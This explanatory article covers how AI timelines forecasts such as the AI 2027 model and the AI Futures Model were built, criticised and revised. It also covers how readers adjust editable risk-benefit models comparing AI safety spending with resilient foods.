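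This turned out to be a bug. The code interpolated between 1.1 and 8.5 on a logarithmic scale, so halfway through the simulation the multiplier was √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.06. Lifland had meant to interpolate the part above 1, from 0.1 to 7.5, and add the 1 back, which gives √(0.1 × 7.5) + 1, or about 1.87. Readers who changed the 1.1 or the 8.5 would not have found the bug, because both values were what Lifland intended.

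In the critique, titotal also accused the team of misdescribing its code. The more complicated model was supposed to begin with RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, and the supplement showed a curve fitted to AI scores on it. But the simulation used dates chosen by the forecasters instead of that curve, and Jurkovic's most likely date fell outside the curve's 80% range. At first titotal called the team's description a falsehood, then withdrew the word after learning that a table in the supplement listed the dates. The AI Futures Project accepts that the text was unclear but denies that it misrepresented anything.

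A graph on the *AI 2027* website caused more trouble because no version of the model had produced its steep curve through METR's data points. Members of the team had posted new AI results that seemed to land on this curve. The caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, while the model used 10%, and the team later found a bug in how it had drawn the 15% curve. Lifland had meant to replace the curve with one generated by the model but ran out of time before publication. He and Kokotajlo apologised but pointed out that the drawn curve was higher in 2025 than the model's typical run. The new results would therefore have looked like stronger evidence for early dates if compared with the model's actual output.

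### Six curves through eleven points

METR's graph had only 11 data points, and titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers. Both curves fit almost equally well. Extended to 2030, one gives an infinite time horizon and the other a time horizon of a few months.

The critique then presents six curves, each with a story about why it is the right one and why any points it misses don't count. The dates below are when each curve reaches the two forecasters' thresholds:

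| Curve | Assumption | 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperexponential | Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 superexponential | Jurkovic's medians, with research speedups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| New normal | The 2024–2025 rate continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| "Quadexp" | Growth speeds up gently, as in the whole data set | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
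| METR's exponential | The long-run rate continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Last gasp | Progress stalls at a 10-hour horizon | never | never |

None of these is titotal's own forecast, and titotal doesn't consider them equally likely. They show that the data fit very different curves. The first four curves all show faster growth than METR's long-run trend, yet the dates when they reach Lifland's threshold span five years.

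Lifland and Kokotajlo liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have fitted in well on their blog. So both sides agree that the data can't determine which curve is right. They disagree about how to choose one, and about whether anyone should publish a forecast when the answer depends mostly on judgement.

### The argument over superexponential growth

The AI Futures Project admits that its reasons for the superexponential case were underdeveloped in April. By December it had better reasons and had concluded that it should have given the case a probability of more than 45%.

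One of its arguments is that the time horizon must at some stage grow faster than exponentially if developers can use a finite amount of effective compute to build an AI that is better than human programmers at every coding task, however long. Such an AI's success rate would never fall below 80% at any task length, so its time horizon would be infinite, and an exponential curve never becomes infinite. METR made the same argument when it introduced the time horizon measure.

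In the critique, titotal objected that an infinite horizon would mean doing a task that takes a person forever. The two sides were using the term differently. If the horizon measures how hard a task is in itself, an infinite one sounds absurd, since some tasks will defeat any AI. But METR's measure is relative to people, so an infinite horizon means only that the AI can do any task people can do, however long the task is. The December reply attributes some of the wider disagreement about horizons to this confusion, and it gives an exact definition that limits how much time and computing power the AI may use. This clarification was among the more useful results of the exchange, and it didn't require running the code.

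The end point alone doesn't determine when the acceleration starts, so Lifland relies on an argument about skills. Long projects depend on planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes, and a person keeps using these same few skills whether the project lasts one year or ten. Short tasks depend more on separate pieces of specialised knowledge. An AI that gets better at planning should therefore improve on all long tasks at once.

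To check the 10% figure, Lifland estimated how hard various doublings would be without looking at what his answers implied for the model. His estimates made each doubling about 7% easier than the last when he compared tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks, and 30% easier when he compared weeks with years. By these estimates, the April formula, which he had chosen himself, was too aggressive for short tasks and not aggressive enough for long ones.

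On LessWrong, titotal raised a different problem. With the median values, the horizon goes from 1,000 work-years to 10,000 in about five weeks. Companies can't add much computing power, data or staff in that time, and the model counts AI's own contribution to research separately, so it's unclear what would cause the jump. A person who takes on a much longer project learns along the way, but an AI company would have to train a new model. Lifland's argument about shared skills suggests why such a jump might need little extra computation, but it doesn't show how the amount could be small enough to add in five weeks.

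Lifland said that someone very confident that the horizon has no built-in acceleration would give a much lower probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, though still above 10% if they kept his other choices. The forecast date therefore depends heavily on this assumption. He did not say what evidence would make him that confident.

### Is a "least bad" model worth publishing?

Lifland replied to the critique the day it appeared, speaking for Kokotajlo as well. He thanked titotal, listed the mistakes he accepted and awarded $500 from a bounty the project had offered for criticism. A second critic, Peter Johnson, also received $500. Lifland said the forecast was still the "least bad" model of AI timelines available, and challenged others to do better.

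Commenting on titotal's post, Ben West asked which less shoddy model people should base their decisions on. In the post, titotal had declined to offer one, instead recommending plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and warning against steps that would be disastrous if the forecast turned out wrong. Another commenter, JWS, who had read a draft for titotal, replied that a bad model can be worse than none, and gave the example of an economics paper on government debt that politicians across Europe used to justify austerity until other researchers found an error in its spreadsheet.

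Lifland mostly agreed with the advice about robust plans but thought nobody could follow it without some probabilities. Someone deciding whether to go to law school is betting on how long lawyers will be needed, even if they never write down a number. He also noted that titotal had never said how likely AGI (AI that matches people at most mental work) was by 2030. Readers can track changes in the distribution that Lifland's side published, but titotal published objections without a forecast, so there is no number to show whether titotal's view changed.

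### Were the parameters tuned to fit?

A LessWrong commenter called Thane, who had never relied much on the technical analysis, now suspected that its details were free parameters, tuned until they supported what the forecasters already believed. Thane wrote that someone who chooses the shape of a curve, and then chooses the sensitive parameters because they feel right, might as well draw the curve by hand. Thane still gave some weight to the forecasters' intuitions, but objected that the publicity made them look like extrapolations of data.

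Lifland accepted much of this criticism. He had tried not to tune the parameters but thought he had probably done so to some extent unintentionally, and he agreed that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast. He had hesitated to add a prominent disclaimer because he feared that people outside the forecasting community would then dismiss the work entirely. The supplement now has a prominent disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

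Building the model changed its builders' minds, which is some evidence that they hadn't simply tuned it to return their starting views. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2027 to 2028 before AI 2027 came out, in significant part because of the timelines model. Lifland's dates first got earlier and then, after revisions, later. But these two people knew the equations best, and their dates moved little compared with the range of dates in the six curves.

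Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and helped present *AI 2027*, offered a different defence. In his view, nobody on the project got their beliefs from the curve fitting. He said they had a broad picture of how AI might develop, wrote it up as a story and used the model to check that the dates weren't crazy, much as a blogger might do a quick calculation mid-post. He would have preferred critics to argue with the story. Lifland described the project's purpose similarly in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), saying the team saw a lack of good scenarios that try to play the future all the way through.

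Thane replied that a check has to be able to fail, and that with enough adjustable numbers, someone can find a curve that fits almost any story, as the six curves had just shown. Kokotajlo thought Habryka's account was somewhat accurate but gave the model too little credit. He said the team had worked on the story and the supplements in parallel for months, and would have rewritten the story if it had concluded from the model that 2027 was implausible. The team did not rewrite it when his median moved to 2028, because 2027 was still his most likely year and a rewrite would have taken a lot of time.

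The team had also checked the model much less carefully than the story. Lifland estimated that it took about 5% as much effort. Hundreds of people reviewed drafts of the story. Later reviewers also received the timelines supplement, but Lifland believed that almost none of them had looked at it. None raised the problems that titotal found two months after publication.

### Who moved

Lifland replied the same day that the critique would not significantly change the project's overall median, but he later edited the reply to say that it plausibly would. Fixing the multiplier bug delayed the simpler model's median by nine months. All the corrections prompted by titotal and Johnson, plus a few smaller ones by the team, moved that median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

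This is a large change, given that the model's main inputs were still the same two people's guesses. Nearly all of it came from reading the code and comparing the model's behaviour with the past. The team also dropped RE-Bench from its next model, started that model's simulation in 2012 so that everyone could compare it with history, and built a web page for exploring it. The AI Futures Project reported that December that the new model puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did, largely because it predicts that AI will speed up research less before then. The bug titotal had found was in the old model's version of this speedup.

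The forecasters moved further from titotal, though, on their biggest disagreement, and now give superexponential growth more weight. Although titotal conceded points of detail, the critic's verdict did not change. When a reader asked for an opinion of the new model in January 2026, titotal was reluctant to go through it all again and wanted to see it tested against real data first. According to titotal, METR's plain exponential had held up for nearly a year, and the superexponential prediction had not.

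That judgement was hard to make on so little data. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 with an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. Extending METR's seven-month doubling from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in February gives 26 minutes for that date, and the April formula, started on 1 April, gives 29. That difference is small for a measure with wide error bars. By the end of 2026, the first curve gives a little over 2 hours and the second about 16, even without research speedups. Measurements should have narrowed this dispute by then, whereas most disputes about AI risk have no such date.

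Soon after titotal's comment, the evidence began to look less consistent with a slow exponential. A METR staff member who had made predictions for 2026 on 14 January found a month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026), that the ones about software engineering were already much too conservative. But faster growth would fit titotal's "new normal" curve, in which the doubling time drops once and then stays constant, just as well as it fits a curve that keeps accelerating.

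Another commenter under the critique, David Mathers, thought that what happens after AI reaches a one-year horizon matters more than whether it gets there in three years or seven, which the two sides were arguing about. In his view, AI with that score might transform the economy soon afterwards or might still be 20 years from doing so. In the simpler April model, a reader who shared that doubt could have raised Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder from 10 years to 1,000. This would have delayed the forecast in the superexponential runs by about four months.

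## What can users change in the AI Futures Model, and how has it been read?

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its *AI 2027* timelines code with the AI Futures Model, which anyone can run and adjust in a browser. It has 33 parameters, according to Thomas Kwa's METR research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo each chose their own parameter values, and the two sets give forecast dates years apart.

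### From automated coding to superintelligence

The model follows one leading AI company through three stages. The first ends with an *automated coder*, AI so useful that the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To estimate how much effective compute this takes, the model plots METR's time-horizon trend against effective compute instead of dates and extends it to a horizon length the user chooses. It then simulates how soon the company reaches that level of effective compute. Slower growth in computing power or staff delays the date, while AI's help with research brings it forward.

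The second stage covers improvements in AI's *research taste*, the judgement that researchers use to set directions, choose experiments and learn from the results. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, in addition to the time that better coding saves in getting it running. The stage ends with a *superhuman AI researcher*, which matches the taste of the best human researcher and makes all human researchers obsolete. The stage goes faster if AI already has good taste when the automated coder arrives, and slower if the company is short of computing power for experiments.

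In the third stage, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence. The AI Futures Project defines this as AI whose lead over the best humans at virtually all mental work is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, but good ideas become harder to find. With Lifland's median values, the growing difficulty of finding ideas outweighs the gains from taste, so each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last if only taste were improving. But in 38% of his simulations, the doublings get faster. Growing computing power can also get the company to superintelligence when better taste alone would not.

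### Sliders, switches and two sets of values

The home page has five sliders beneath its three main graphs. The team picked them because they affect the results most, and it reports a sensitivity analysis on another page. The advanced parameters section also has checkboxes that turn off some of the model's features. Like the switches in GATE, these let users change a little of the model's structure as well as its numbers.

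One of the widest disagreements between Lifland and Kokotajlo is over the time horizon that an automated coder needs. At launch, Lifland's estimate was 125 years of human work (the site rounded it to 130) and Kokotajlo's was 3 years, a difference of about 5.4 doublings. Both used a median doubling time of 5.5 months at that point, so covering the gap would take about two and a half years on an exponential trend, and less on an accelerating one. The disagreement would be hard to settle by measurement, because nobody can time a person on a 125-year task.

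Kokotajlo and Lifland both changed their inputs in April 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that new METR measurements led Kokotajlo to shorten the doubling time to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut his required horizon from 3 years to 1 because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Anyone can check the new doubling times against METR's data, but the shorter horizon was a judgement about what the data mean, and a less impressed reader would have no reason to adopt it. After these and smaller changes, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

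### Whose forecast was on the screen?

The website's default forecast originally used Lifland's median values, and a note at the top left said so. The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post and the Daily Mirror nevertheless presented the result as Kokotajlo's view, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The Guardian's headline was about a "leading AI expert" who had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity.

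The same newspapers compared 2027, the most likely year in the old forecast, with the date the new model gave for median values. AI forecasts usually have a long tail of late dates, which puts the median later than the most likely year, so comparing the two suggests a delay even if the forecast hasn't changed. The actual delay was smaller. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 between April 2025 and January 2026.

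Some of the project's readers also took the displayed date as the team's view. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's launch post, one reader treated a move from 2027 to 2031 as the main news and said the team had lost some trust as a result. Kokotajlo told another reader that his own shift was more like 2027 to 2029.

The project responded by making Kokotajlo's values the default. This matches what the newspapers had assumed, but a visitor who overlooks the label can now mistake his view for the whole team's. The AI Futures Project's home page avoids the problem by showing team members' forecasts for automated coding as separate curves.

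### One assumption, twenty years

The most contested input is how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. A value of 1 makes the horizon grow exponentially with effective compute. Kokotajlo prefers a superexponential trend, but when he tried the exponential one and kept his other values fixed, the projected arrival of the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. When he also entered the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent data, the projected arrival was 2030.

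Kokotajlo wasn't sure he should have kept his other values fixed. Someone who rejects the superexponential trend probably also interprets time horizons differently and might choose a different requirement for an automated coder. The dispute over the earlier model's 15-nanosecond test also involved inputs that depend on each other.

The reader who asked titotal about the new model in January 2026 had also set this input to 1 and got a date of 2042. Kwa found that changing the input could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

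A physicist commenting on the launch post thought the exponential trend should be the default. The physicist argued that a programmer might spend ten years of a career writing software, so an AI with a ten-year horizon would already be superhuman. The horizon could keep growing past that point at the same exponential rate, much as chess programs kept improving after they beat every human. Another reader pointed to Moore's law, which has remained exponential even though faster computers have helped engineers design better chips for decades.

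Kokotajlo replied by describing a graph of the quality of someone's work against the time they spend on it. AI's line starts higher because it produces a decent first attempt immediately, but a person's line is steeper. The time horizon is where the lines cross. In an invented example, AI starts 10 points ahead and gains 1 point an hour while a person gains 2, so the person catches up after 10 hours. If AI gains 1.5 points an hour, this takes 20 hours, and at 1.9 it takes 100. At 2 the person never catches up, so the horizon is infinite. Steady improvement in the slope of AI's line therefore makes the horizon grow faster and faster.

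The physicist objected that the lines aren't straight, since both people and AI gain less from each extra hour. That raises a much better question than whether a trend "must" go to infinity, because researchers can test it by giving AI systems and people more time on the same tasks and comparing how much they improve. Kokotajlo had already listed this slope among the evidence he wanted and said it could change his view a lot in either direction. They reached this question by arguing about the model's structure, and the slider only showed how much the model's results depended on the answer.

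### Forecasting from the coding speedup

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that disagreement about the trend could lead to "vastly different predictions". They also weren't sure that any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They therefore added two other *anchors* to the model, trends that can set how much effective compute an automated coder needs. One is the coding speedup, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies, and the other is revenue. Visitors choose an anchor from a dropdown menu.

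The authors first explain the speedup method with a model that has only three parameters. A speedup of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so the model tracks the excess over 1 and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate. If u is today's speedup, U is the speedup from an automated coder and d is the doubling time of the excess, the wait is:

t = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a speedup of 2x today, a speedup of 20x for an automated coder, and a doubling time of 5 months for the excess over 1x. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. If today's speedup is only 1.04x, which he considers roughly the lowest plausible value, the excess starts at 0.04 and needs nearly 9 doublings, or 44 months. Counting from August 2026, the speedup would reach 20x in about May 2028 in the first case and April 2030 in the second.

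| Speedup today | Doubling time of the excess | Speedup from an automated coder | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 months |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 months |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 months |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months |

The 1.04x comes from a METR study that found speedups of 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thought these figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The 4x is the average from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff. Changing the starting value from 1.04x to 4x moves the date by only about two and a half years.

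The doubling time comes mainly from the same company. In Anthropic's surveys of its employees, the estimated speedup was 1.25x for one model and 4x for another seven months later, which implies that the excess over 1x doubled about every two months. The second model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually capable for its date, and correcting for that gives about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly out of deference to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower. Employees may well overestimate how much AI helps them. If they always inflate the excess by the same factor, the starting value is too high but the doubling time is still correct. But the surveys weren't quite alike, since the first figure is a median among 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean.

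The full model uses the current speedup and its growth rate to calculate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. It also allows for changes in the growth of computing power and staff. The revenue anchor relates the leading AI developer's revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points, and users have to guess what revenue will be when coding is fully automated. Revenue is easier to observe than a speedup, but it also depends on business decisions, such as how much computing power a company uses to serve customers rather than for research.

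### The authors' adjustments

None of the model's authors simply adopts its result as a forecast. In January 2026 Lifland expected an automated coder about a year and a half later than the model predicted with his values. He wanted to allow for undiscovered mistakes and for shortages of training data. The older model had given him December 2028 when his own estimate was 2030, and he now thinks 2030 was closer. For AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work, he moved the model's date a year and a half earlier, because the model leaves out the automation of chip research and the wider economy.

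Kokotajlo, by contrast, initially trusted the model mostly over his intuition that automated coding was at most five years off. He kept its median but widened the range on both sides. In August, Brendan Halstead put the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 at 60% rather than the model's 70%, which seemed overconfident to him. A critic who copies an author's settings exactly may therefore get a date the author doesn't believe, and no slider produces the author's actual forecast.

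Lifland and his co-authors also admit that they may have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland did look at the output of the simple speedup model before setting his speedup inputs. This approach is an improvement on 2025, when he thought he had probably tuned the old model somewhat without meaning to. The choice of inputs can't be fully blind, though, since anyone who knows the formula can see that going from 2x to 20x takes a little over four doublings.

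### When three anchors agree

Kokotajlo was struck that all three anchors gave basically the same date for an automated coder. He said he had guessed the parameters without working out what date they would give, so the agreement made him slightly more confident.

The agreement among the three anchors gives their dates some support, because timed coding tasks, staff surveys and company revenue are different kinds of evidence. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and each anchor depends on a threshold that nobody has observed. The anchors also differ only in how they set the effective compute for an automated coder. They share the rest of the model, including the projections of computing power and the account of how AI speeds up research, so an error there would affect all three dates.

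Less than three months later, new evidence suggested that the shared part had such an error. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. With Kokotajlo's August inputs, the most aggressive on the team, the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. The team considered several explanations but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong.

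The team then kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x in November 2026. In those simulations, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The date moved later when the team also required a speedup of 1.2x in May, since that implies slower growth. This filtering selects the combinations of inputs, out of thousands, that match a measurement, so nobody has to adjust the inputs by hand. However, it keeps the equations that made the measurement look so unlikely.

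All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%.

A reader had asked that month why his forecasts and Lifland's weren't getting closer, and which milestones would resolve the difference. Lifland named none and agreed that the situation was somewhat concerning. Sharing a model had not brought their forecasts closer together, but one outside report led them both to forecast the same year for this milestone.

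### What outsiders did with it

Few outside users seem to have published results from their own settings. On the forum's copy of April's post, *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), one forecaster first placed their views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, but after checking their numbers found they were close to Lifland on both automated coding and expert-level AI. They added that their views weren't very stable on reflection.

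Kwa went further and spent about 15 hours building a replacement with eight parameters that doesn't use time horizons. If AI can do a share f of AI research tasks in almost no time, people can concentrate on the rest, and research labour speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f). Automating half the tasks gives a 2x speedup, and automating 99% gives 100x. The share rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and never reaches 100%. Kwa's median date for 99% automation is around the middle of 2032.

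The results are most sensitive to how quickly research gets harder and how much extra effective compute it takes to automate more tasks. Over Kwa's range for the second input, going from 50% to 99% automation takes about 1,000 to 240 million times as much effective compute. At Kwa's starting growth rate of 13-fold a year, that would take 2.7 to 7.5 years without any acceleration. Researchers could narrow the range by repeating speedup studies or by counting how many tasks AI takes over each year. METR's note concludes that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification. But Kwa took most of the inputs from other timelines models and from asking around, so the agreement between the two models isn't independent.

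Other critics have disputed the measurements. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. A user could allow for the OpenAI gap by making the required horizon 33 times longer, which adds about 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Naam also found that the gap was growing, so the user would also need a longer doubling time.

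The coding speedup is also hard to agree on. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, withdrew much of an earlier endorsement of METR's report on Anthropic. The endorsement had relied on a 7x speedup of researchers' work, which was in line with informal emoji polls of Anthropic's staff. Tadepalli calculated that at that speedup, the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. OpenAI had asked its own researchers about such tradeoffs, and their answers implied a speedup of only about 1.3x. But they were comparing the best AI with the older GPT-5.2, so the speedup over having no AI is probably larger.

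These figures cover research work in general, not just coding. If they are used as rough inputs to the three-parameter model, with Kokotajlo's other values, 7x gives a wait of 8 months and 1.3x gives 30 months.

Tadepalli mainly objects to a later step. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often accept that AI may soon automate AI research, but think a lack of data from other fields will stop it from becoming an expert in them. Evidence that research at Anthropic has sped up doesn't address this. The AI Futures Project calls its model's conversion from research ability to general ability very rough. A sceptic could accept the 1.7x speedup and a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and still expect superintelligence much later.

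## How do readers put their own values into editable estimates and risk-benefit models?

Users of the AI Futures Model can change its inputs and a few of its features. Someone who copies a model built in Guesstimate or Squiggle can also rewrite every formula. People mostly use these two tools for smaller calculations, such as how much a donation might reduce the risk from AI. These calculations often include moral assumptions as well as forecasts, so two people who agree on every forecast may still get different answers.

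### Turning a range into a distribution

Guesstimate users put a probability distribution in a spreadsheet cell by typing a range as "low to high". The software can turn the range into any of three distributions, according to Guesstimate's *Input Types*. Ozzie Gooen's launch post, *Guesstimate*, defines the ends of the range as the 5th and 95th percentiles, so a range means the user thinks there is a 90% chance that the true value lies within it.

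Modellers often choose the log-normal distribution, which The Uncertain Future also used for most of its questions. If L and H are the ends of the range:

median = √(L × H)

σ = ln(H / L) / 3.29

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

Here σ is the width of the distribution on a logarithmic scale, and 3.29 is the number of standard deviations that the middle 90% of a normal distribution spans.

For example, *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) includes an estimate of the value of AI safety research. It assumes that doubling the work on AI safety would avert 0.1% to 10% of the catastrophes that AI would otherwise cause, with a median of 1% and a σ of 1.4. The mean is higher, about 2.7%, because of a few high values. The paper also assumes that recruiting one researcher now would eventually add 0.75 to 5 people to the field,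 including that researcher, with a median of 1.9 and a σ of 0.58.

Squiggle, which comes from Gooen's Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, starts from Guesstimate's syntax. A simplified version of the calculation takes three lines:

```
averted = 0.001 to 0.1
added = 0.75 to 5
effect = 1.4 * averted / 500 * added
```

The 500 is the average size that Denkenberger and his co-authors expected the field to reach before risky AI arrives. The 1.4 allows for diminishing returns, since the first of 500 extra researchers achieves more than the average one.

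When two independent log-normal distributions are multiplied, their medians multiply and their widths combine as √(σ₁² + σ₂²), which is 1.5 here. One recruit therefore averts 0.0005% to 0.07% of the risk, with a mean of 0.017%, or about one part in 6,000. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends would give too wide a range, 0.0002% to 0.14%, because both inputs are unlikely to be extreme at once.

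When a reader edits these numbers, the top of a range matters most. Raising the low end of the first range tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, increases the mean by only about half, while raising the high end from 10% to 20% nearly doubles it. But a log-normal distribution has no upper limit, so after the second change about a seventh of the mean comes from impossible cases in which doubling the work averts more than 100% of catastrophes. For several other probabilities, Denkenberger and colleagues used beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1.

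Visitors to a public Guesstimate model can change a number and watch the results update, but they must copy the model to save their version. Squiggle users can share models on Squiggle Hub. *Announcing Squiggle Hub* says that every model there was public at launch, and describes it as more powerful than Guesstimate but less visual.

### AI safety or food for a nuclear winter?

Denkenberger and his co-authors wanted to know whether money would do more for humanity's long-term future if it went to AI safety or to *resilient foods*. These are foods such as mushrooms that people could still produce if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun. The authors put the model on Guesstimate and gave it two sets of inputs. Denkenberger chose one set, partly from a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes, and Anders Sandberg chose the other. These are the averages:

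| Input | Denkenberger and survey | Sandberg |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of preparing resilient foods | $80 million | $40 million |
| How long the preparation stays useful | 20 years | about 75 years |
| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Yearly chance of a sudden 10% fall in food production | 3% | 0.9% |
| Share of humanity's long-term potential lost in a nuclear war | 42% | 7% |
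| Share lost after a 10% fall in food production | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of the loss from nuclear war that preparation would prevent | 30% | 20% |

The two sets nearly agree on the chance of nuclear war, where history provides some evidence. Denkenberger began with a published analysis of how false alarms could start a war between the United States and Russia. It implied a chance of about 2% a year, and allowing for 47 years without such a war lowered that to under 0.8%. Sandberg reached about 0.7% from the absence of any nuclear war since 1945. (The table shows lower figures because both versions assume that more peaceful years will follow.)

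Denkenberger and Sandberg disagree most about the long-term damage from a 10% fall in food production. Their estimates differ by a factor of more than 400, and nobody has data to settle it. The disagreement matters when each event's yearly chance is multiplied by its damage to get an expected yearly loss. Denkenberger's inputs give a loss of 0.39% from food shocks and 0.25% from nuclear war, while Sandberg's give a loss from food shocks more than a hundred times smaller than the loss from nuclear war.

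This difference barely shows in the headline result. For the next dollar spent, resilient foods came out 400 times as cost-effective as AI safety with Denkenberger's inputs and 100 times with Sandberg's. For the hundred-millionth dollar, the figures were 6 and 4. Both men would fund resilient foods, but someone who compared only the totals would miss that they had different disasters in mind.

The authors also tested how many inputs they had to move to the pessimistic end of their ranges before AI safety became the better use of the next dollar. It took three with Denkenberger's inputs and five with Sandberg's. Sandberg's took more mainly because his ranges are narrower, so their pessimistic ends are less pessimistic. A forecaster can therefore make a conclusion look more robust on this test just by being more confident.

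Both versions use the same AI inputs, and the authors did not test how sensitive the results were to them. The inputs put the chance of an AI catastrophe over the next century at about 5%. If all else stays the same, the value of AI safety work rises in proportion to that chance, so a reader who puts it somewhere between 22% and 32% would rate the hundred-millionth dollar about equally valuable in either field. The concerned forecasters who gave 25% fall within that range. For them, the disagreement between Denkenberger and Sandberg might matter less than the chance of an AI catastrophe, which is the same in both versions.

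The authors' ties to resilient-food research are another reason for caution, although two of the four have also published on AI safety. They sent the survey to 32 researchers, and eight replied. Four of the eight were affiliated with ALLFED, which ran the survey and promotes resilient foods, and two had co-written the paper. The authors acknowledge that this probably biased the answers in favour of resilient foods.

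An earlier version of Denkenberger's model counted only the chance that civilisation would collapse and never recover. In that version, the hundred-millionth dollar for resilient foods was about half as cost-effective as AI safety. The later version added other kinds of long-term harm, such as survivors developing worse values, and changed many inputs. Readers of the first version could have added those harms only by making a copy of the model, because adjusting its numbers would not have been enough.

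There is some evidence that people reuse these models. Denkenberger and his co-authors took the AI half of their comparison from the Oxford Prioritisation Project, which had built it from work by the researchers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey. They then raised several of its inputs, including the total risk of existential catastrophe and the cost of a researcher. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz helped improve their estimates of nuclear war. But these people were all building on the work or helping with it. No opponent seems to have published a rival version, even though the authors invited readers with different views to try the model. No Squiggle model of AI risk from 2025 or 2026 seems to have attracted competing versions either.

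### Extinction risk and the moral weight of a shrimp

Donors can compare work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk using the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model that Rethink Priorities, a research group, released in 2023. Users choose a distribution for each input and set its range. The model then draws 150,000 samples and calculates the benefit per $1,000 in a common unit based on years of healthy human life.

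For AI, users can set how much a project reduces the near-term risk of extinction and enter a yearly extinction risk for each of several future eras. The defaults include a chance that an AI safety project causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened. The moral settings include how much the welfare of a chicken or a shrimp counts compared with a human's, and how far into the future to count, which defaults to 1,000 years.

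Beyond 1,000 years, the results depend mainly on how long humanity lasts and how fast it spreads through space. The model assumes that settlers move outward at a constant speed in every direction, so the volume they occupy grows with the cube of both speed and time. Doubling the speed makes room for eight times as many people. If a user assigns even a small probability to fast expansion, the average value of work on extinction risk becomes enormous, almost regardless of the other inputs.

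When users of the model count a long future, a project's average benefit depends on a few rare samples, so it can switch between positive and negative from one run to the next. Rethink Priorities found that the average took billions of samples to stabilize. A user who changes an input and sees the average move may not be able to tell whether the change or chance caused it, which makes the model hard to use for settling an argument.

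The inputs may also be linked in ways that the model leaves out. Rethink Priorities describes a world where projects are more likely to backfire if humanity is going to spread quickly. Backfires would then destroy the most valuable futures, and the average value of work on extinction risk could become hugely negative.

One early user learned from a result that contradicted their intuition. They had expected a project costing over $10 billion to affect the outcome of misaligned AI in more than 10% of possible futures, and were surprised that it had no effect in over 99.6% of the simulations. But they gave little weight to the model's ranking of causes, because the inputs for extinction risk seemed to be placeholders.

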